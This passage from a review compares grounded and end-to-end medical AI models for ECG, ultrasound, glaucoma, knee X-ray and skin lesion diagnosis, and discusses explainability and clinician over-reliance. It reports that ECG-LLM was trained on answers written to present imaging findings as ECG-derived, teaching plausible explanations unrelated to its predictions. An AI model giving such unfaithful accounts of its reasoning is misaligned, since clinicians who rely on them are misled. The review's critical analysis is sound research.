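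### A ranking that reversed outside the test set

Glaucoma progressively damages the optic nerve. This widens the "cup", the hollow in the disc where the nerve leaves the eye. In *A hybrid multi model artificial intelligence approach for glaucoma screening* (Sharma, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025), one network outlines the cup and disc in a photograph of the retina and also classifies the eye directly as glaucoma or normal. A second, much smaller network classifies the eye from measurements of the outlines, such as the ratio of cup to disc. The two approaches share photographs, diagnoses and the main network, so this is one of the best-matched comparisons available. A third system combines both outputs with those of detectors for bleeding and nerve-fibre damage.

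| AUROC | From measurements | Direct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, all glaucoma | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.957 |
| Test images, earliest stage only | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.912 |
| Real-world screening | 0.925 | 0.878 | 0.925 |

The direct classifier was clearly better on the test images, especially for early disease, when the cup may have changed little. The measurement network did better in real-world screening. The direct classifier detected 93% of glaucoma cases in the test images but only 57% in screening, where the measurement network detected 92% but gave more false alarms. The cut-off alone doesn't explain this reversal, because changing it would alter these percentages but not the AUROC.

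The direct classifier may have learned features of the training cameras or patients that did not carry over to screening. A cup-to-disc ratio has the same meaning in any photograph if the network outlines the cup and disc correctly. Segmentation can fail, however, as it did when the retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues was used on images from a new scanner. Results from a single screening population are not enough to show which approach generalises better.

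Hand-designed features don't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) tested a glaucoma model that combined hand-designed and learned features. Its AUROC fell from 0.897 within datasets to 0.580 across datasets, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The hand-designed features described image texture, which clinicians don't measure.

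### Adding a measurement to an end-to-end model

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Clinicians grade it partly by the peak speed of blood through the valve, which they measure with Doppler ultrasound. *Comprehensive aortic stenosis characterization using multi-view deep learning* (Ieki, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoNet-AS, which combines networks that grade ultrasound videos directly with an automated measurement of this speed.

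Adding the speed raised the AUROC for severe stenosis from 0.939 to 0.964 on the main test set, and by 0.004 to 0.006 on three others. Both versions used the same patients, labels and video networks, but the combined version also had information from the additional Doppler images that supplied the speed. The labels came from clinical reports, and the clinicians who wrote them would normally have considered the speed. The main results don't include a model that uses only the speed, so they don't show how much the videos add to it.

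### LuminaECG

The LuminaECG system in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* is a vision-language model with two billion parameters. It receives a picture of an ECG on which software has already coloured the waves. Its developers built each training example in three steps:

1. A program based on NeuroKit finds the waves in all twelve leads and computes 303 values, including the intervals.
2. Software draws the ECG on a standard paper grid and colours the P waves green, the QRS complexes red and the T waves blue.
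3. GPT-4o writes a report from the values and the ECG machine's own diagnosis, without seeing the picture.

The model learned from about 720,000 examples to write the report from the picture. New ECGs go through the first two steps as well, so the model always receives the wave boundaries. It can estimate a QRS duration by comparing the width of a red segment with the grid. The table shows its average errors on 79,981 recordings kept out of training.

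| Average error | LuminaECG | Best general-purpose model | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.4 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| PR interval (ms) | 9.0 | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 4.5 | 14.4 | 24.8 |

The same program supplied the reference values and the coloured boundaries, so, as with CXReasonAgent, agreement with the reference values can't reveal the program's mistakes. Those mistakes may matter most for the PR interval, because in Oh and colleagues' test NeuroKit2 marked many P-wave starts that the cardiologists had not. The table therefore shows how well the model reads the coloured segments rather than how accurate its measurements are.

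The general-purpose models were tested on the same recordings but had no training on the coloured pictures, and they may not have measured the PR interval at all. GPT-5.4, Claude 4, Qwen3-VL-235B and the model LuminaECG was fine-tuned from all had average PR errors between 24.8 and 25.0 ms. Such similar errors would be unlikely if the four models were measuring the interval, but would be expected if they always wrote a typical value. In two published cases, all four gave a PR interval of 160 ms, although one of the patients had atrial fibrillation and so had no PR interval to measure.

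LuminaECG's recall of urgent findings was higher than that of the general-purpose models but still low. On 4,396 recordings from PTB-XL, it found 50.8% of 2,569 urgent findings, while no general-purpose model reached 10.3%. It recognised atrial fibrillation in 92% of cases and left bundle branch block in 70%.

Some of the competing models' scores are hard to believe. ECG-R1 recovered only 1.1% of urgent findings in MIMIC-IV-ECG, yet it answered 80% of Oh and colleagues' opening questions correctly on recordings from the same collection. The instruction to write an eight-part report in Chinese may have caused much of this failure.

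On CODE-test, a set of 827 Brazilian ECGs, LuminaECG's F1 score averaged 0.840 over six diagnoses, slightly above an emergency-medicine resident (0.829) and below a cardiology resident (0.862). An end-to-end network that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 scored 0.925 on the same recordings and labels. The two models differed in size and training data, and the older network had the advantage of training on ECGs from the same Brazilian telehealth service as the test set. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that LuminaECG's grounding produced better diagnoses than end-to-end training.

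The argument for grounding depends more on how well models transfer between hospitals. LuminaECG's developers trained it and a ResNet, a conventional network that takes the raw signal, on recordings from the same hospital, then tested both elsewhere.

| Average F1 over six diagnoses | LuminaECG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-test, Brazil | 0.840 | 0.470 |
| Chapman–Shaoxing, China | 0.644 | 0.350 |
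| PTB-XL, Germany | 0.678 | 0.049 |

The two models used the same source recordings, but LuminaECG received coloured pictures as input and full reports as training labels, while the much smaller ResNet received signals and a list of diagnoses.

The ResNet's F1 of 0.049 is so low that it suggests a fault in the set-up, such as a mismatch in sampling rate, voltage units or diagnostic labels, rather than an ordinary loss of accuracy in new patients. A program that diagnosed a condition in every patient would find every case, so its F1 would be 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of patients who have the condition. If each of the six conditions affected only 3% of patients, this program would score 0.058, more than the ResNet. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* doesn't explain the low score. It describes the two models as comparable on recordings from the original hospital but doesn't report the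 ResNet's score there.

Neither the main text nor the appendices include a test that removes or corrupts the coloured overlay. The only ablation is a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, so the improvement could come from the colours, the structured reports or simply training on 720,000 examples of the task. Training a copy on uncoloured pictures with the same reports would separate the effect of the colours from the other two. Extending a red segment by 30 ms, without changing the trace, would show whether the stated duration and the diagnosis change with the overlay.

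### Sorting errors by stage

A grounded model may be easier to repair than an end-to-end model of equal accuracy, because its developers can look for the stage at which a wrong diagnosis arose. If the system computes its decision from the measurements, they can proceed as follows:

1. Replace the model's measurement with a trusted one. If the diagnosis becomes correct, the measurement was wrong, and the developers should improve the part that finds the waves or landmarks.
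2. If the diagnosis is still wrong, apply the stated criterion to the trusted measurement by hand. If this gives the same wrong diagnosis, the criterion is unsuitable or needs information that the measurement doesn't contain. The developers can change the rule without retraining the measuring network.
3. If the calculation by hand gives the right diagnosis, the model drew a wrong inference from a correct measurement. The developers can retrain the decision stage or replace it with a fixed rule.

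LuminaECG's published reports contain errors that resemble each type, although it doesn't compute its diagnoses from the numbers it prints. For one patient with atrial fibrillation, it gave a heart rate of 59 instead of 62 and called the rate slow, which suggests that a measurement error took the rate below the usual limit of 60. For another patient, it called a rate of 87 "mildly above the upper normal limit", but the usual limit is 100, so the criterion was wrong. It also described a QTc of 486 ms as near the upper limit in one report and a QTc of 449 ms as mildly long in another. No single cut-off could justify both descriptions, so at least one was a wrong inference.

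The same approach could explain LuminaECG's low scores for sinus bradycardia. Sinus bradycardia is a normal rhythm at a slow rate, so a model that measures heart rate accurately should recognise it easily. LuminaECG's average error in heart rate was under half a beat per minute on recordings from its original hospital, but its F1 for sinus bradycardia was only 0.512 on PTB-XL and 0.440 on Chapman–Shaoxing. It may have measured the rate wrongly on those recordings, the people who labelled them may have used a different cut-off, or its diagnoses may not have followed from the heart rates it reported. Comparing each reported heart rate with the signal and the label would distinguish these explanations, but *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* does not report this comparison.

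The Attention U-Net disagreed with the line rule on 290 of 2,000 mammograms (14.5%). All of these must be measurement errors, because the reference applies the same rule to the radiologist's points. The model disagreed with the expert's overall judgement on about 356 images. When applied to the radiologist's points, the rule rated 1,253 images as good, while the expert rated 1,463 as good, so the two must disagree on at least 210 images.

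Better landmark detection alone can't raise agreement with the expert above 89.5%, unless detection errors happen to offset the rule's errors. In about 280 of the model's 356 disagreements with the expert, the expert accepted the image and the model rejected it, which is what an overly strict rule would produce. Denizoglu and colleagues note that a radiologist may accept a line that misses the muscle by a few millimetres. Allowing that tolerance might help more than a better network, although the study didn't test it.

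Physicians attributed 63% of ECG_ReasonEval's disagreements with cardiologists' notes to errors in marking the waves. In spine imaging, Li and colleagues favor outlining the whole spine because errors on individual vertebrae carry through to the Cobb angle.

Even when the measurements are good, the criterion applied to them can also be the weak stage. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Function*, Tokodi, Kagiyama and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of detecting high pressure in the left ventricle from ultrasound measurements: a learned model that uses nine measurements and a set of fixed guideline rules. Among 130 Japanese patients, with a catheter measurement as the reference, the learned model had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.694 for the 2016 guideline and 0.634 for the 2025 version.

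The patients and catheter results were the same for both methods, but the measurements only partly overlapped, and model size couldn't be matched because the guideline rules don't have one. Many patients lacked a measurement that the guidelines require, which put the rules at a disadvantage. Tokodi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to clinics where some measurements are missing. Neither method classified the ultrasound images directly, so the study doesn't show how an end-to-end model would compare.

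Hong and colleagues point out that developers can't measure the performance of each part of an end-to-end model separately. Developers can count errors by diagnosis or patient group and use heat maps to look for suspicious regions. The mammogram classifier's heat maps sometimes highlighted irrelevant tissue, which is a reason to distrust the classifier but doesn't identify what to fix.

Cropping the image before grading it adds only one stage that can be checked. Du and colleagues found that their pelvic outlines closely matched a radiologist's on 40 scans, so poor cropping probably caused few of the wrong grades. Their classifier correctly graded only 47% of grade 2 scans and often confused grades 1 and 2, but it gives no measurement that could show whether it missed an erosion or got its severity wrong.

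Counting errors by patient group can suggest what data to collect. EchoNet-AS was worse at detecting severe stenosis in 80 patients whose aortic valve has two leaflets instead of three, with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.985 in the whole group. The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few patients. Ieki and colleagues suggest that the shape of these valves and the off-centre jets of blood through them may be responsible. Training on more such patients is the obvious remedy, but because the system also measures the peak speed of blood through the valve, its developers could first check whether that measurement is correct in these patients.

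## Predictions for which clinicians have no recognised measurement

Cardiologists know how to measure the blood speed that EchoNet-AS uses, but for some other predictions they have no recognised measurement to make on the recording. In those cases, a grounded model could measure every interval correctly, base its decision only on those intervals and still miss the disease, because the intervals contain too little information about it.

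### Conditions hidden in an ordinary ECG

Cardiologists long had no reliable way to recognise a low ejection fraction from an ECG. In 2019 Attia and colleagues trained a network on ECGs from 44,959 patients whose ejection fractions were known from ultrasound, and it detected low ejection fractions with an AUROC of 0.93. The same year they published a network that identifies patients with atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded while their rhythm is normal. A clinician cannot check this second prediction by looking for the usual signs of atrial fibrillation, because they are absent from the ECG whether the prediction is right or wrong.

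EchoNext, which Poterucha and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of disease. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* says that it looks for any of several conditions that normally require an ultrasound scan, including a low ejection fraction, a thickened ventricular wall, serious valve disease and fluid around the heart. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that EchoNext was trained on more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans and had an AUROC of 0.852.

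In a comparison with cardiologists, EchoNext was right 77% of the time and the cardiologists 64%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. Doctors who saw the model's score were right 69% of the time, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. They would have been right more often if they had always followed the score, but they had no visible sign of when it was right.

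A language model can make such a prediction look easier to check than it is. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer written questions about the heart from an ECG. On 5,442 ECGs with matching ultrasound results, its F1 score was 0.77 for a thickened ventricular wall, 0.67 for aortic stenosis and 0.55 for a low ejection fraction, but only 0.10 for fluid around the heart. The model found 78% of patients with a low ejection fraction, but 58% of its positive answers for that condition were wrong.

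Another language model wrote many of ECG-LLM's training answers from patients' records, including scan results, without seeing the ECG trace. Selivanov and colleagues told it to present imaging findings as something the ECG could reveal and not to mention imaging. Some examples also included "clinically plausible intermediate reasoning" from ECG findings to the condition of the heart. Like GEM, ECG-LLM can therefore learn to write a convincing explanation that it did not use to make its prediction.

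### How much the standard measurements recover

Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, tested how much of this performance ordinary ECG measurements can achieve. They trained a deep network on the raw signal, and several simpler models on measurements commercial software made from the same ECGs, to detect an ejection fraction below 35%. The table gives the AUROC on 11,518 patients at Stanford, where they trained the models, and on two outside groups.

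| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Five measurements, weighted sum | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| T-wave height in lead aVR | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

At Stanford, the 555 measurements recovered about 95% of the network's advantage over guessing (0.5), and the five measurements recovered about 82%. Most of the information about this supposedly hidden condition was therefore in quantities that software already measured.

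But 555 measurements are too many for a clinician to check. They include the area under the QRS complex in a single lead and the angle of the T wave in a horizontal plane, and the model combines them through 6,350 cut-offs. The five-measurement model is much easier to verify, because a clinician can measure all five by hand and repeat the calculation. Reducing the model to five measurements lowered its AUROC by 0.08.

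In UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers, the network did worse than the five measurements. Only 96 of the 34,280 participants had a low ejection fraction, so both figures are uncertain. Hughes and colleagues suspect a difference in how the ECG machines process the signal, but could not find one. The make of machine alone doesn't explain the drop, because Columbia also used General Electric machines and the network did well there.

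For other conditions, standard measurements recover less of deep learning's performance. In *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the public EchoNext data, where the target is the whole group of structural heart diseases. A simple model given age, sex and five standard ECG measurements had an AUROC of 0.748. A smaller public version of EchoNext, which receives the same seven values plus the waveform, reached 0.820. For past atrial fibrillation, Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier measurement-based model that did far worse than deep learning, although the two results come from separate studies.

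### Familiar names for unfamiliar information

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried to make the prediction explainable without losing accuracy. They used a network that scores each ECG for 71 conventional diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack. A second model converts each score and each of the seven standard values into a contribution to the patient's risk, then adds up the contributions. Its AUROC was 0.828, slightly higher than the end-to-end model's.

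A clinician can check whether an ECG shows atrial fibrillation, but that may not be enough to check the score. In *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the same 71 scores to detect low ejection fraction, and the best single predictor was the score for "normal ECG". The network calls an ECG normal if this score is above 0.370, but the best cut-off for detecting low ejection fraction was 0.0036, about a hundredth of that. Both the network and a cardiologist would call ECGs with scores of 0.02 and 0.002 abnormal, but the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for low ejection fraction.

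The difference between 0.02 and 0.002 has no clinical name, and a cardiologist could not confirm it on the trace. It is a form of leakage, an unintended and unexplained residual. It may also be why the 71 scores gave a higher AUROC than the end-to-end model (0.884 compared with 0.852).

### What an established grade can miss

Restricting a model to recognised measurements also assumes that those measurements capture what matters in every patient. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption for the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, using the same collection of knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. Black patients in the collection rated their knee pain 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than other patients did. If the grade captured the damage that causes the pain, comparing patients with the same grade should remove most of this gap. It reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted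 for 9% of it.

They then trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score, rather than a radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. Among held-out patients with the same network score, the remaining gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% of the original gap. The score also predicted pain among patients of the same race, which is evidence that the network was not simply inferring race from the image. The grade and the radiologists' other standard findings explained only 73% of the variation in the network's score, so the score was not just a finer version of the grade.

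Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that the grade dates from the 1950s and was based on a population that was not very diverse. The diversity of the network's training data also mattered. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from training, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large diverse samples.

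The grade describes joint damage and was not designed to predict pain, so a network trained on pain has an advantage. Neither predicts an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%. Still, the X-rays evidently contain information about pain that the standard findings omit. A concept bottleneck model that reproduced the grade perfectly would omit that information too, so a radiologist could check every bone spur and joint space, find no mistake and still underestimate the damage behind a patient's pain.

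Using the network's score could affect treatment. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which patients are considered for surgery if a knee has both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They could not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, or determine which features of the knee the network had used.

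### Using known measurements or finding new ones

A developer can accept the loss of accuracy and use only recognised measurements. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* (Kawakami, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that does this, detecting a low ejection fraction from the numerical values of an ECG. A clinician can check those values but can't recover information that the values leave out.

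Researchers can also look for new measurements, and one of the five that Hughes and colleagues selected shows that this can succeed. Clinicians often ignore lead aVR, but the height of the T wave there, which they can measure with a ruler, was the best single predictor of the five and worked about equally well in all three groups of patients.

Most attempts to explain a network do not produce a measurement like this. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) reports heat maps centred on the QRS complex and T wave, and infers from them that its model relies on physiologically relevant features. The heat maps mark locations on the ECG but do not specify what a clinician should measure there.

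Other researchers compare a model's score with measurements of the heart itself. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) calls its scores physiologically grounded, but the rank correlation between its score for weak pumping and the ejection fraction was only −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect match. Even a strong correlation would show only which heart conditions accompany a high score, not what a clinician should look for on the trace.

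A new measurement is useful as a check only if its definition is precise enough for two people to get the same value and it predicts the disease in new patients. If it is also meant to explain an existing network, changing it on the trace should change the network's output. Developing such a measurement takes much longer than training the network, and may fail if the useful information is spread over many small features.

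### Splitting a score into a measured and a residual part

A third approach, which would also suit the unnamed values in the leaky bird model, is to keep the unexplained information in a separate channel and display its contribution. The model adds two terms:

z = m + r, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here m is calculated from recognised measurements, r is the residual that a network adds from the raw signal, and p is the probability of disease. Hughes and colleagues published the weights of their five-measurement model, which can serve as m:

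m = −9.10 + 0.00369 T + 0.0203 Q + 0.0197 H − 0.000476 D + 0.00673 C.

T is the height of the T wave in aVR and D is the lowest point of the QRS complex in lead V3, both in microvolts. Q is the QRS duration in V3 and C is the QTc, both in milliseconds, and H is the heart rate. The two patients below and their residuals are invented.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR | −200 µV | 0 µV |
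| QRS duration in V3 | 100 ms | 160 ms |
| Heart rate | 75 | 90 |
| Lowest point of QRS in V3 | −1,000 µV | −1,500 µV |
| QTc | 430 ms | 480 ms |
| Measured part, m | −2.96 | −0.13 |
| Residual, r | +2.50 | +0.10 |
| Probability from measurements alone | 5% | 47% |
| Final probability | 39% | 49% |

Suppose a clinic orders an ultrasound scan for anyone whose predicted probability is above 20%. Patient B would get a scan even without the residual, so a clinician who confirms the five measurements has checked the basis of that decision. Patient A gets a scan only because of the residual. The five values may all be correct, but they support a probability of 5%, so confirming them does not verify the 39%.

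A reviewer should therefore distrust the display as an explanation whenever removing the residual would change the decision, though the prediction may still be right. A negative residual needs particular attention because it can cancel a warning. If patient B's residual were −1.5, the final probability would be 16% and the clinic would not order the scan, despite the abnormal measurements on the screen.

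How the prediction divides between the measured part, m, and the residual depends on how the developers train the model. If they train both parts together, the network may also learn to use QRS duration, and the residual will then include information that belongs in m. Fitting m first and then holding it fixed reduces this problem. Even then, much of what the network would add to the five measurements could come from values that software can measure. At Stanford, a more flexible model of the same five measurements raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.88, and using the 555 measurements raised it to 0.92.

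Developers can also report how often the residual changes a decision and how often those changes turn out to be right. They can compare the residuals at a new hospital with those from the original one. If the residuals rise for almost every patient after a change of ECG machine, the likely cause is the machine rather than a sudden increase in heart disease.

### Validation by outcomes and the individual patient

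Some clinicians and researchers would put the effort into prospective trials instead of explanations. Clinicians already rely on tests that they can't check by eye, such as the blood test for the hormone fragment NT-proBNP, which they use to screen for heart failure. They trust it because studies have shown how well it performs. If a trial shows that patients do better when doctors use a model, an explanation may add little. Requiring recognised measurements could even deprive patients of a better test, as the knee study suggests.

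*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* summarises the ARISE trial, in which a hospital in Taipei used an AI model to identify heart attacks on ECGs. The time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes, and the odds of cardiac death were 27% lower. The result comes from a single hospital, and heart attacks often have visible ECG signs. But the trial tested whether using the model helped patients, which checking measurements could not establish.

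The objection is that a trial measures average performance and doesn't identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. At one cut-off, Hughes and colleagues' deep network detected 86% of patients with a low ejection fraction, and 40% of its positive results were correct. A clinician who knows these figures can expect six of every ten positive results to be false, but can't tell which six. The average may also not hold elsewhere, as in UK Biobank.

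When clinicians have no recognised measurement for a prediction, checking familiar measurements may not identify its errors, but a different test often can. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a network that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. If 200 people in a population of 100,000 had the disease, the network would detect 174 of them and raise about 9,980 false alarms. Scans could correct these false alarms, at considerable expense, even if nobody knew which features of the ECG the network had used.

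The 26 people the model missed would not get a scan. A clinic could scan a random sample of patients with negative results to estimate how many the model misses, but that again gives an average. Predictions of past atrial fibrillation are even harder to check, because the abnormal rhythm comes and goes, so a week of normal monitoring doesn't prove that a positive prediction was wrong.

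## Whether clinicians catch more errors when shown the measurements

A clinician can miss a wrong diagnosis even when the evidence against it is visible. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region for whom ECG software had reported one of those two rhythms. The software was wrong for 89 of them. A doctor can often recognise this mistake from the ECG trace, because a normal P wave before every QRS complex is evidence against both rhythms. Yet the primary care doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, because of a wrong diagnosis.

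Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain why clinicians miss errors. The two physicians who took Oh and colleagues' test chose the right measurement range at least 93% of the time, but they had been asked for a measurement. In a clinic, nobody asks them for one, and the diagnosis is already printed at the top of the page.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated reports from routine hospital records with the versions that physicians signed. The physicians had changed 31.3% of them. They added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term, and they deleted "anterior infarct" (an old or new heart attack at the front of the heart) from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of their reports, and those with 16 to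 23 years changed 41.5%. The study had no independent diagnosis to compare with, so an unchanged report may have been correct, or the physician may not have checked it.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it lets the person verify the answer with acceptable effort. In their main example, a computer reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the computer also draws the route, a person can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the computer's answer could still be right, because another route may exist.

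Marks on an ECG trace save effort in the same way as the route drawn through the maze. Fok and Weld also consider a harder maze with three exits, where the computer names the nearest one. They expect that drawing only the route to that exit wouldn't help much, because a person would still have to work out the routes to the other two. Many diagnoses also require comparing alternatives. For example, a clinician shown only a QRS duration of 142 ms still has to tell left from right bundle branch block.

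To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results on people who made decisions with AI advice, and check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. By their classification, the explanation made verification possible in five of the 29, and all five showed this benefit. In the other 24, either the benefit was absent or people did just as well with the AI's answer and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Only one of the 29 tasks was medical, the treatment of sepsis, and its explanations listed influential features instead of anything a doctor could measure.

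They also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness when someone has to make a single decision. The argument holds for first-degree AV block, which the PR interval defines. It is weaker when the measurement only partly determines the diagnosis, because a clinician who confirms the number may wrongly assume that this also confirms the rest of the reasoning.

A clinician who catches an error also still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI model that is right 10% of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. When the model is wrong, they have to rely on their own ability, so someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the model's help, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

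Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. A study has to count the two separately, because an explanation that makes people agree with the software more often will raise their accuracy whenever the software is more accurate than they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments outside medicine that did this. In one experiment with visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. How well people recovered from the AI's errors varied with the task and the form of the explanation.

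### A measurement that cardiologists could redraw

The largest trial that showed clinicians a measurement on screen concerns ejection fraction. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,495 heart ultrasound studies to a first reading by AI or by a sonographer, the technician who normally makes the measurement. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the studies. They saw the left ventricle outlined on the video and could change the ejection fraction by moving the outline.

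| | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the value by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Change moved the patient across the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Median review time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

Doctors use an ejection fraction of 35% as the threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, so the corrections counted in the third row are most likely to affect treatment.

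Greater trust in AI is unlikely to explain the smaller number of corrections, because the cardiologists mostly couldn't tell whether AI had drawn the outline. They guessed correctly for 32% of studies, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest. Their final values were closer to the earlier reading when AI had drawn the outline. The AI outlines were therefore probably better starting points, except on poor images, where the average change was about the same in both groups (4.2 and 4.3 points).

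The trial also provides evidence that displaying a measurement influences the person checking it. In the AI group, the final value differed from the earlier cardiologist's by more than 5 points in half of the studies, but the reviewing cardiologists changed the displayed value by that much in only a sixth. He and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A cardiologist shown 45% may accept it, even though they might have arrived at 39% by drawing their own outline.

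The trial shows that cardiologists can review an outlined measurement in about a minute and that they change some of the measurements. It doesn't show whether the outline helped them find errors, because both groups saw the ejection fraction with an outline they could edit. It also doesn't show how many errors they missed, because the only standard was another cardiologist's reading.

### Named features on a skin lesion

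Experiments in dermatology come closer to testing the drawing, because the same doctors made diagnoses with and without the supporting evidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used software that looks for features dermatologists already know, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The software reports melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, so the features are a faithful explanation of the diagnosis. The screen shows the name of each feature and an outline of where the software found it.

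In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: unaided, with the software's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and the features. The diagnosis alone raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The table shows the effect of adding the features.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the software, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
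| Agreement with the software when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.34). The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose much more, by 12%, and their trust in the software's diagnoses rose by 18%. Both increases were clearly significant. They trusted the software equally whether it reported high or low certainty.

The last row of the table matters most for catching errors. For every 100 wrong diagnoses, clinicians rejected 37 when they saw only the diagnosis and 32 when they also saw the features. This difference could also be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about one more rejection with the features to eleven fewer. But the interval excludes any large improvement, even though the features were familiar, faithful and marked on the image.

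A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when the AI also named features (p = 0.013), a gain of a little under half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and with the features second, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

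The software in the follow-up was more accurate and showed only its most confident feature instead of all of them, which probably made the display easier to check. Its explanations were also no longer guaranteed to be faithful. To use more training images, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the features. Accuracy rose anyway, which fits Fok and Weld's view that a person making one decision can benefit from an unfaithful explanation. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

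Eye tracking in the follow-up suggests how much the dermatologists checked. Among the 25 who used a dedicated tracker, those who agreed with the software's diagnosis fixed their gaze 19.4 times per image without the features and 22.6 times with them. An average fixation lasted 0.31 seconds, so the features added about one second of looking per image. When the dermatologists disagreed with the software, they fixed their gaze 28.7 times with the features. They looked most when they already suspected a mistake, but they are most likely to miss a wrong diagnosis when they find it convincing.

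### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

The best-known negative result is about heat maps, so it applies to measurements only indirectly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the AI model's predictions with explanations, and the rest saw only the predictions.

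For three of the cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia, so an attentive clinician had a reason to reject the prediction.

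| Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

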